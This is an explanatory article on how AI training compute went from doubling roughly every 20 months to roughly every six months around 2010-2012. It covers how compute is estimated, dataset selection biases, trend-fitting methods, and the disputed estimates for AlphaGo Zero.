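# The change in the growth rate of AI training compute around 2010 to 2012

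## Training compute and the change in its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in the final training run of a machine learning model, a program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. From the 1950s until about 2010, the training compute of well-known models doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computer chips improved. Since then it has doubled roughly every six months. This change in the growth rate (the break, for short) came around 2010 to 2012. By 2025, the largest models took millions of times more computation to train than they would have if the earlier pace had continued.

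Most of the models in the period of faster growth are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In an image network, the first layers might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. More weights mean more operations for each example, and developers who enlarge a network usually train it on more examples too, so the total number of operations grows quickly.

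### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of floating point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, in a training run. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, would complete about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP if it ran at full capacity for a year, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025).

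That graphics card could in principle do the computation used to train AlexNet in under four hours. AlexNet is the University of Toronto image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of modern deep learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates that training it in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The same database lists about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and the card would need some 450,000 years to do that much computation.

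Some analysts measure training compute in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training AlexNet took between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

*AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis, argued that the number of operations used to train a single model is more likely to track how powerful the best models are than chip speed or data centre size. A laboratory may own many chips but be unable to use them all on one model, because there are limits to how far it can split the work into parallel pieces. The analysis named compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress, and focused on compute partly because it is the easiest to measure.

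Training compute is easy to measure, but a model can be important without using much of it. By OpenAI's figures, the Transformer, the 2017 design on which most leading general-purpose models now rest, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. That is only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet used, while the largest training run that year used around 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

### A bend in a straight line

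Training compute ranges from about 10^17 to 10^26, so on an ordinary chart tall enough to show Grok 4, AlexNet would be too close to zero to see. Analysts therefore plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by ten (one order of magnitude). Exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, appears on such a chart as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. The change in growth rate appears as a bend where the line becomes steeper. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found no noticeable jump in compute between the slow period and the fast one.

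The growth rate of training compute is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore first described a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. People often use the law loosely to describe computing performance in general. In that sense it is a natural baseline, because a laboratory that spends the same sum on chips for every project, and trains for the same number of weeks, will see its training compute rise about as fast as chips improve. Growth at three or four times that pace needs a further explanation.

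Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models and estimated that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, leaving exceptionally large models out of the second figure. OpenAI, using far fewer models, had earlier estimated a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012 and 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The estimates for the later period differ mostly because they cover different years and models, but both show that growth sped up a great deal.

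The fast growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Notable models are those that meet a test of importance, such as many citations or a record result. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated growth by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for frontier language models, which are the largest by training compute at their release.

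### From doubling times to yearly growth

Some of these figures are doubling times and others are yearly multiples. The number of doublings in a year is 12 divided by the doubling time in months, and the yearly multiple is 2 raised to that number. A doubling time of 5.7 months gives 12 / 5.7 = 2.11 doublings a year, so compute grows by a factor of 2^2.11, or about 4.3, each year.

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Source of the figure |
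|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.50 | 1.41 times | 32 times | Moore's law; OpenAI for 1959 to 2012 |
| 21.3 months | 0.56 | 1.48 times | 50 times | Sevilla and colleagues for 1952 to 2010 |
| 5.7 months | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 2.2 million times | Sevilla and colleagues for 2010 to 2022 |
| 3.4 months | 3.53 | 11.5 times | 42 billion times | OpenAI for 2012 to 2018 |

The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. Growth of 4.1 times a year is a doubling every 5.9 months, and 5 times a year is a doubling every 5.2 months.

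Doubling times are a treacherous way to compare growth rates. The gap between 24 and 21.3 months looks larger than the gap between 5.7 and 3.4, yet it hardly matters, while the smaller-looking gap separates a factor of two million per decade from a factor of 42 billion. Rounding can mislead as well. Sevilla and colleagues print the slope before 2010 as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and anyone who converts that rounded slope gets a doubling time of 18 months instead of 21.3. (Their paper has 21.3 months in its results table, "roughly every 20 months" in its abstract and 18 months in its conclusion.)

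AlexNet and Grok 4 provide a quick check on these growth rates. Training Grok 4 took about 1.06 billion times as much compute as training AlexNet, which is 30 doublings in just over 153 months, or one every 5.1 months. Two hand-picked models can't establish a trend, but this is close to what Epoch AI finds for frontier models. If compute had kept doubling every 21.3 months from AlexNet onwards, it would have grown about 150-fold by July 2025, to 7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one seven-millionth of what Grok 4 used.

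### Doing more with each operation

AI also improves because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match it with 44 times less compute, a drop from 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012 to about 1.1 × 10^16.

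Effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown took OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 and multiplied it by 25, the efficiency gain that image networks had reached by 2018. Someone still using the methods of 2012 would therefore have needed a 7.5-million-fold increase in compute to match the largest systems of 2018.

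Hernandez and Brown called this estimate speculative. It combines figures from two different tasks, since the 25 comes from recognising photographs and the 300,000 from a system that plays Go. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because their method measures only the efficiency gains made after a model has first reached the target. It therefore leaves out any gains AlexNet made over earlier techniques.

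Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much better models get. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both measures, and mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5, released only a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with around 5 times less training compute. The two models come from different companies, which may have differed in efficiency all along, so this comparison does not show a fivefold improvement in a month.

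The usual pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency is known much less precisely than the growth of training compute. The AlexNet result implies about 1.7 times a year, Bengio and colleagues cite 2 to 6 times a year for more recent AI, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites 3 to 60 times.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI since 2012 tend to blend the questions of whether the growth rate of training compute changed, what changed it, and how much of the progress since then the change explains.

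A list of models with their dates and FLOP counts is enough to show that the growth rate of training compute changed. It also shows that the date of the change is imprecise, since Sevilla and colleagues got nearly the same doubling times whether they started the fast period in 2010 or in 2012.

The same list can't show what caused the change, because the line would bend in the same way whether laboratories had bought more chips or run the same chips for longer. Finding the cause requires evidence about budgets, hardware and training methods.

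Explaining progress is harder still, because it requires guessing what researchers would have achieved after 2012 if compute had kept doubling every two years. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade to scale, but compute would have grown somewhat at the old rate too. At OpenAI's rate, compute grows 300,000-fold in about 62 months. At the old rate it would have grown sixfold in that time, so the change in growth rate accounts only for the growth beyond that.

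This point matters to anyone who uses the years after 2012 to estimate the return on research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the recent pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the same kind of return for several types of software, including computer chess. If the return is above one, meaning that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually brings more than a 1 percent rise in efficiency, then AI systems that do AI research could in principle speed up their own improvement without any new hardware.

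Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI researchers grew tenfold between 2012 and 2018, or 3.3 doublings. Effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold, or 22.8 doublings, but most of that growth came from extra hardware. Research accounts for only the 25-fold efficiency gain, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling of researchers brought about 1.4 doublings of progress. Crediting research with all the growth in effective compute would overstate that return as almost 7 doublings.

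Even a return of 1.4 could be too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some algorithmic improvements deliver their full benefit only at large scale. If so, part of the 25-fold gain might have been worth much less had compute still doubled every two years. If half of the gain's 4.6 doublings depend on the extra compute in this way, the return drops to 0.7, below the threshold of 1. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that accounting for this cuts the apparent return about threefold, to below 1.

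The choice of years is another difficulty. An estimate that begins in 2012 covers only years of rapid compute growth, so it has no slow years for comparison. Analysts sometimes choose the starting year for convenience. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) begins its series in 2010 because that was the first year with data on compute, training time and dataset size.

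## Estimating each model's compute and choosing which models to count

Few papers report how many operations a training run took, so most points on a chart of training compute are estimates made afterwards. Analysts work from either the design of the network or the machines that trained it. OpenAI described both methods in the appendix to its 2018 analysis.

### Counting the operations

Training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

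A forward pass takes one example through the network from input to output, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass that follows it in training, which is used to adjust the weights. For every layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the full cycle takes about three times as much. This is a rule of thumb, since the first layer, for example, needs only the weight calculation because there is no earlier layer to pass the error back to.

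The forward pass takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Some authors count the pair as one operation, and a reader who misses this will get half the right answer. Another easy mistake is to count weights instead of connections, which would make AlexNet's training compute look 12 times too small. AlexNet applies the same small sets of weights at many positions in an image, so each image requires 750 million multiply-and-add steps even though the network has only about 60 million weights.

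AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, which gives:

(750 million × 2) × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 = 4.86 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI reports the result as 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The 3 percent difference presumably comes from rounding the inputs for display, and it doesn't matter.

For language models built on the Transformer, the formula shortens to 6 × weights × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments the model trains on. This shortcut can overestimate compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, counts the original Transformer's operations layer by layer and finds 3.1 × 10^8 per token in the forward pass. Training used 7.5 billion tokens, so the total, including the backward pass, is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 because it counts all 213 million weights, though nearly a third of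 them sit in lookup tables that turn words into numbers and need no arithmetic.

### Timing the hardware

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Papers seldom report it, and OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent for graphics chips (GPUs) and 17 percent for ordinary processors (CPUs).

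AlexNet's developers wrote that training took "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33 = 4.96 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI rounds this to 500 petaFLOP, about 6 percent above its count of the operations. The agreement is meaningful because the two calculations share almost no inputs. The count uses the size of the network and the amount of data, while the other estimate uses the speed of the cards and the length of the run. At full speed the cards would have completed 1.5 × 10^18 operations, so the count implies a utilisation of 31 or 32 percent, close to the assumed 33 percent.

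Some of that closeness is luck. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn measured utilisation on a single graphics card and found values between 0.3 and 0.75 for most network designs. A value of 0.75 would have put the hardware estimate for AlexNet at 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, more than double the count. OpenAI's other double estimates are further apart:

| Model | Counting operations (petaFLOP) | Timing hardware (petaFLOP) | Larger divided by smaller |
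|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 470 | 500 | 1.06 |
| Seq2Seq, translation | 7,300 | 8,100 | 1.11 |
| VGG, images | 8,524 | 10,000 | 1.17 |
| DeepSpeech2, speech | 26,000 | 21,000 | 1.24 |
| Neural Architecture Search, images | 1.9 million | 2.8 million | 1.47 |

In Epoch AI's own comparison of the two methods on a few models, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI recommends counting operations where possible, because this doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

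The two methods can agree and still be wrong, because both depend on the same reading of what the developers trained, and analysts can read a paper differently. For example, the two estimates for Seq2Seq are only 11 percent apart, but Epoch AI now lists the model at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, seven or eight times as high as either.

Estimates differ much more for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 200 times the 6.5 × 10^20 that Epoch AI lists. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and generating those games took far more computation than adjusting the weights did. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because it leaves out the computation used to generate the games. The 300,000-fold figure depends on this one model.

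### How large the errors are

OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true value for models from after 2012, and within an order of magnitude for older ones. Older models are harder to estimate because early computers varied a lot in design and many old papers left out details of the machines. Some early programs also calculated with whole numbers, and Epoch AI counts those operations as if they were floating point. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. To allow for this error, they refitted their trend lines 1,000 times to resampled data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

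Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty. According to its documentation, a "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90 percent probability. An estimate can be uncertain even when the hardware and training time are known. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one graphics card, but its developers did not report which number format they used, and that alone could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on second-hand reports and is labeled "Speculative", so its 90 percent range is about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

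An estimate can depend heavily on one guess, as it did for Google's 2016 translation system. OpenAI had the training time for a research version, but the production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data in one pass instead of ten, so it took 10 to 100 times more computation. OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the research version by 32, the geometric mean of that range.

Errors like these affect the break only if they drift with time, because the break is a change in growth rate, which is the slope of the trend line. Random errors scatter the points around the line, and an error that affects every model equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Suppose the earliest models used ten times less compute than estimated and the models around 2010 used ten times more. Total growth from 1952 to 2010 would be 100 times larger, and the doubling time would fall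 from 21.3 months to 17.7, still about three times as long as the doubling time afterwards.

Only a far larger error would make the break disappear. The trend lines of Sevilla and colleagues start at about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 and end at about 6 × 10^22 in 2022. A single straight line between those points would pass through 4 × 10^19 in 2010, more than 90 times what AlexNet used two years later. On the fitted lines, the typical 2010 model used 10^15 FLOP or less, so the estimates for that year would have to be at least 40,000 times too low.

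Researchers were switching from ordinary processors to graphics chips around the time the growth rate changed, and OpenAI assumes that utilisation is about twice as high on graphics chips. If true utilisation was the same on both, estimates based on hardware time would include one false doubling, equal to about six months of growth at the later rate.

### The runs that nobody counts

Developers usually train many versions of a model before the one they publish, to compare designs and find good hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers often don't report the others. Epoch AI also leaves out trial runs but counts pre-training, the initial training on a large general dataset that often comes before training on a narrower task.

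OpenAI made an exception to the rule for Neural Architecture Search, in which Google researchers used a program to try out 12,800 small networks. OpenAI counted all of them because the search itself was the published result. Each network took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total. One of the largest points on the chart is therefore the sum of many small training runs, of a kind excluded from the totals for other projects.

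The omitted runs can account for most of a developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on such compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

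If final runs' share of all compute stayed constant, leaving out trial runs would lower the trend without changing its growth rate. There are no comparable figures for 2012, but suppose final runs took half of all compute then and a tenth in 2024. Total compute would have grown five times more than the charts show, which is 2.3 extra doublings on top of roughly 25, so the charts would slightly understate the later growth. For the charts to show a speed-up that didn't happen, the final-run share would have to have risen steeply after 2010. Even a rise from 1 percent to 100 percent would add only 6.6 doublings to the charted growth, while the faster pace added about 18 between 2010 and 2022.

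### How a model gets into a dataset

The early samples were small. OpenAI chose models that were "relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues counted 15 of them, and a later addendum contributed 10 more from before 2012. Selecting for heavy compute use makes sense for tracking the largest training runs, but is little help in tracking typical ones. OpenAI listed some influential results that used little compute separately and left them out of its trend. One of these, the variational autoencoder of 2013, took less than 5 × 10^14 FLOP, about a thousandth of AlexNet's total.

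Sevilla and colleagues selected 123 models. Each had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in at least one way: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on previous results or use in a notable setting. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so they relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards.

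They then removed models with unusually low compute, meaning more than two standard deviations below the average of models published within a year and a half of them. The paper reports five removals in its text but marks seven in its chart. Many of the removed models came from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. The researchers first picked out the odd points by eye and then set the cut-off to match. They kept unusually large models by default because they most wanted to study those. Removing only low points raises the level of the trend, and where the removed models are recent, it also makes the later slope a little steeper. Removing five or seven models out of 123 probably makes little difference, though.

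Epoch AI's current database grew out of that list. It now has 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, but only 1,429 have a figure for training compute and only 1,128 meet a test of notability. Analyses of the trend use even fewer. For one estimate of growth since 2010, Epoch AI started with a database of over 2,700 models and kept 428 after removing older models, those that were not notable, and those without a date or a compute figure.

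The tests for including a model have also changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets the citation threshold at more than 5,000, although Epoch AI still listed 1,000 on the database's main page in July 2026. A model can also qualify through a state-of-the-art result, historical significance, more than a million monthly users, the discretion of Epoch's staff, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher). When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute.

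The cost test selects models directly on the quantity the chart is supposed to measure. It lets in expensive recent models that might otherwise be excluded, which tends to steepen the recent part of the trend. But it can't have created a bend around 2010 to 2012, because a leading model could then be trained on two graphics cards in under a week. Sevilla and colleagues also found the bend without any such test.

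### Could the selection create a false break?

Records of early models are sparse. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years, and it had found the older ones mostly through textbooks and reviews. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their trend for the slow period to only 19 models, about one every three years.

The effect depends on which models are missing. If they are mostly low-compute experiments spread evenly over time, adding them would lower the trend without changing its slope. Sevilla and colleagues think a wider search would be more likely to find low-compute experiments from the 2000s than from the 1960s. Adding those would lower the trend at the end of the slow period, making its growth look even slower and the later acceleration larger.

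Missing models from the 2000s that used a lot of compute would be a more serious problem. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as especially thin outside deep learning, and textbooks might well have stopped mentioning a compute-heavy system from a rival tradition. Including such systems would raise the trend at the end of the slow period and make the break smaller. They would remove the break only if they were typical of their time and used close to the 4 × 10^19 FLOP that a straight line requires in 2010.

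Citation filters also introduce hindsight bias. Researchers cite the earlier work that successful methods built on, and after 2012 the successful methods were the ones that used a lot of compute. A compute-heavy model from 2008 that led to no later work is much less likely to pass the filter than a compute-heavy forerunner of AlexNet from 2011. This is the most worrying of these biases because it could steepen the trend around the break itself. It would not explain why compute kept growing quickly for the next decade, because a filter that only favoured larger models from 2011 onwards would produce a single jump and then a return to the old growth rate.

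For recent models, the filter may have the opposite effect. Sevilla and colleagues expected that including a higher proportion of large, recent and famous models would lengthen their estimated doubling times. In their data, compute was growing more slowly for the very largest models than for the rest.

Undisclosed compute mostly affects estimates for recent years. Epoch AI's notable-models database gives the training hardware for only 38 percent of closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights), according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the missing models are larger than average, the recent end of the trend would be too low, and the trend would understate the later growth rate.

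Filling these gaps can introduce the opposite error. When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. This overestimates compute for models that were trained unusually efficiently. Epoch tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are already based on that relationship.

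None of this dates back to 2012. Secrecy could have created a false break in the trend only if companies had trained much larger models before 2010 without publishing them. Evidence from Google suggests otherwise, since the neural networks it published in 2012 used about as much compute as AlexNet, which came from a university.

### Ten models from 2010 to 2012

Epoch AI lists 18 notable models from these three years with a compute estimate. Ten of them show the spread:

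| Model | Developer | Date | FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward NN, handwritten digits | University of Montreal | May 2010 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 0.0007 |
| Pooling CNN (NORB), images of toys | University of Bonn | September 2010 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 0.003 |
| RNN LM, language | Johns Hopkins University | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
| CNN Committee (MNIST), handwritten digits | IDSIA, Switzerland | September 2011 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
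| CNN Committee, traffic signs | IDSIA, Switzerland | October 2011 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 0.002 |
| Dropout (ImageNet), photographs | University of Toronto | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 0.57 |
| Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner, images | Google | July 2012 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 1.28 |
| LSTM LM, language | RWTH Aachen University | September 2012 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 0.04 |
| AlexNet, photographs | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
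| DNN EM segmentation, microscope images | IDSIA and SUPSI, Switzerland | December 2012 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1.02 |

AlexNet's training compute was near the top of this group but not the highest. The median of all 18 models is 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, an eighteenth of AlexNet's figure, and the model with the most compute used about 1,700 times as much as the one with the least. Among the eight models from 2012, compute differs by a factor of up to 140.

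Much of the spread in compute comes from the task. In one 2012 paper, Toronto researchers tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on several image datasets. The ImageNet version took 63 times as much compute as the version for CIFAR, a set of tiny images. IDSIA's two committees (groups of networks that pool their answers) appeared about two weeks apart, and their compute differs by a factor of more than 50.

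An error of a factor of 2 or 3 in any one estimate is small compared with this scatter, and the choice of models affects the measured growth rate much more. From the Montreal network of May 2010 to AlexNet, training compute doubled in under three months on average. From the Johns Hopkins language model, published only four months after the Montreal network, to AlexNet, it doubled every 7.7 months, and from Google's feature learner to AlexNet it fell.

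## Fitting growth rates and dating the break

Analysts estimate the growth rate from the slope of a line fitted to the whole sample, so that the estimate doesn't depend on any two models. The main evidence about when growth sped up is whether and where the lines fitted to different periods meet.

### Drawing the line

Most published growth rates come from a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithm of compute:

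log10(compute) = a + b × date in years

Here b is the slope in orders of magnitude a year, and a sets the height of the line. The standard method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b, or about 3.61 / b. A slope of 0.17 gives about 21 months and a slope of 0.63 gives 5.7.

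The squaring gives extreme models a lot of influence. A model ten times above the line adds 1 to the sum, while a model 100 times above it adds 4, so a few outliers will tilt the line a good deal. Outliers at the beginning or end of the period tilt it most because they are farthest from the middle.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated a margin of error for the slope using a method called the bootstrap. With a sample of 98 models, for example, a computer draws 98 times at random, putting each model back after drawing it, so some models come up more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the drawn models and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting slopes is the interval. The procedure also includes the random errors that Sevilla and colleagues added to each compute estimate.

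The bootstrap shows when a sample can't support a trend. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.0 months for 25 vision models from 2009 to 2022, with an interval of 5.1 to 7.4. For 36 language models it was 4.8 months (4.1 to 6.2). For 13 game-playing systems it was 4.5 months, but the interval runs from minus 4.1 to 35.5. The lower bound is negative because some of the redrawn samples sloped downwards, which gives a negative doubling time.

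These intervals reflect random variation in which models were sampled, but not the selection biases described in the previous section, because resampling a biased dataset produces another biased sample.

### The rates before and after

OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, but it gave no uncertainty intervals for either figure. It noted that the booms and busts of AI funding hardly appear in the older data, which start in 1959 with the perceptron, an early neural network.

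Sevilla and colleagues fitted the slow and fast periods twice, once with the split at 2010 and once at 2012:

| Period | Models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Fitted compute at start and end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 1 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^15 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 1 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 |
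| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 1 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^22 |

The intervals for the growth rates before and after 2010 do not overlap. The fastest plausible rate before 2010, a doubling every 16 months, is well under half the slowest plausible rate afterwards.

The summary table in the same paper gives slightly different intervals, 17.0 to 29.3 months before 2010 and 4.3 to 9.0 months after. The difference for the early period is trivial and could come from new random draws. The later interval looks like a mistake. The fitted line in that row rises from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 11.5 doublings, or five and a half years of growth at 5.7 months per doubling, but the row is supposed to cover twelve years. The interval most likely belongs to a fit that stopped around 2016.

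The choice of interval for the doubling time greatly affects estimates of long-run growth. Over ten years, an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months implies that compute grows by a factor of about 10,000 to 250 million. An interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months narrows that range to about 670,000 to 17 million.

The speed-up also appears among record-setting models, those that used more compute than any earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues found that record compute doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 (14.4 to 30.4) and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 (3.1 to 11.9). There were only ten records in the first period and seven in the second. Records are outliers by definition, so they describe the largest training runs better than the general trend.

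### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 205,000, and one of 5.7 months multiplies it by about 1,500. Sevilla and colleagues warned that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards rapid developments by roughly a factor of two. That is about right for the difference in growth rates, but after five years the projections of compute differ by a factor of 140.

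The two analyses differ in their sample, their end date and their treatment of very large models. To separate these, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017, and over the years that followed:

| Window | All models, doubling time in months | Without the exceptionally large models |
|---|---|---|
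| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |

Sample size explains little of the difference between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7 months found by Sevilla and colleagues. Using 31 models instead of OpenAI's 15 or so, over nearly the same years, raises the doubling time only to 3.7 months. Leaving out the exceptionally large models raises it to 4.5 months, and also extending the period to 2022 raises it to 5.7. Sevilla and colleagues write that either the longer period or the separate treatment of large models is enough to explain the difference. The longer period clearly is enough, but separating the large models closes less than half of the gap. However, the interval around the 4.5-month estimate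 includes 5.7.

The interval for the doubling time of all models in the short window runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both rival figures. Five years of data were not enough to distinguish them. OpenAI published 3.4 months without an interval, so readers could not see how uncertain the estimate was.

In the table, growth is faster in each half of the period than over the whole. This can happen because each line is fitted separately, so the second need not start where the first ends. For all models, the line for the first window ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the second starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line through both windows has to average over that drop, so it is flatter than either half. Combining the two doubling times, 3.7 months and then 4.5 months, without accounting for the drop would therefore overestimate the decade's growth.

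The step comes from a few huge systems near the end of the first window, mostly the Go-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2017. Sevilla and colleagues interpret these as the start of a separate trend, in which companies began in late 2015 to fund flagship models that used around 100 times more compute than ordinary notable models. They estimate that the compute of these flagships then doubled only every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1). OpenAI's series mixed the two groups just as the second appeared, which made growth look steeper than it was in either group.

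The evidence for two distinct groups of models is thin, though the explanation is reasonable. Sevilla and colleagues first marked the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Lower thresholds changed the doubling time of large models from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the estimated growth rate depends little on the cut-off. But any rule that selects each year's most compute-intensive models will produce an upper group, whether or not those models are different in kind. Sevilla and colleagues express little confidence in the distinction themselves.

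### The weight of AlphaGo Zero

The case for a fast start depends a good deal on one system, AlphaGo Zero. It is the highest point in OpenAI's series and falls near the end, where an outlier can strongly affect the fitted growth rate. Epoch AI's current estimate of its training compute is more than 200 times lower than OpenAI's.

As a rough illustration, suppose 15 models are spread evenly over five years, with compute doubling every 3.4 months. Lowering the second-to-last model's compute by a factor of 215 reduces the fitted slope from 1.06 to 0.92 orders of magnitude a year and raises the doubling time to 3.9 months. The same change to one model from late 2017, in a sample of 98 spread evenly over twelve years, moves the doubling time by less than one percent, because the model is near the middle of the date range and the sample is much larger.

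Comparisons between AlexNet and a single later model are more fragile still. The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, apart from the second row:

| From AlexNet to | Date | Growth in compute | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 14,000 times | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's estimate | October 2017 | 300,000 times | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's estimate | October 2017 | 1,400 times | 5.8 months |
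| ResNeXt-101, an image network | May 2018 | 18,500 times | 4.7 months |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | May 2020 | 660,000 times | 4.8 months |

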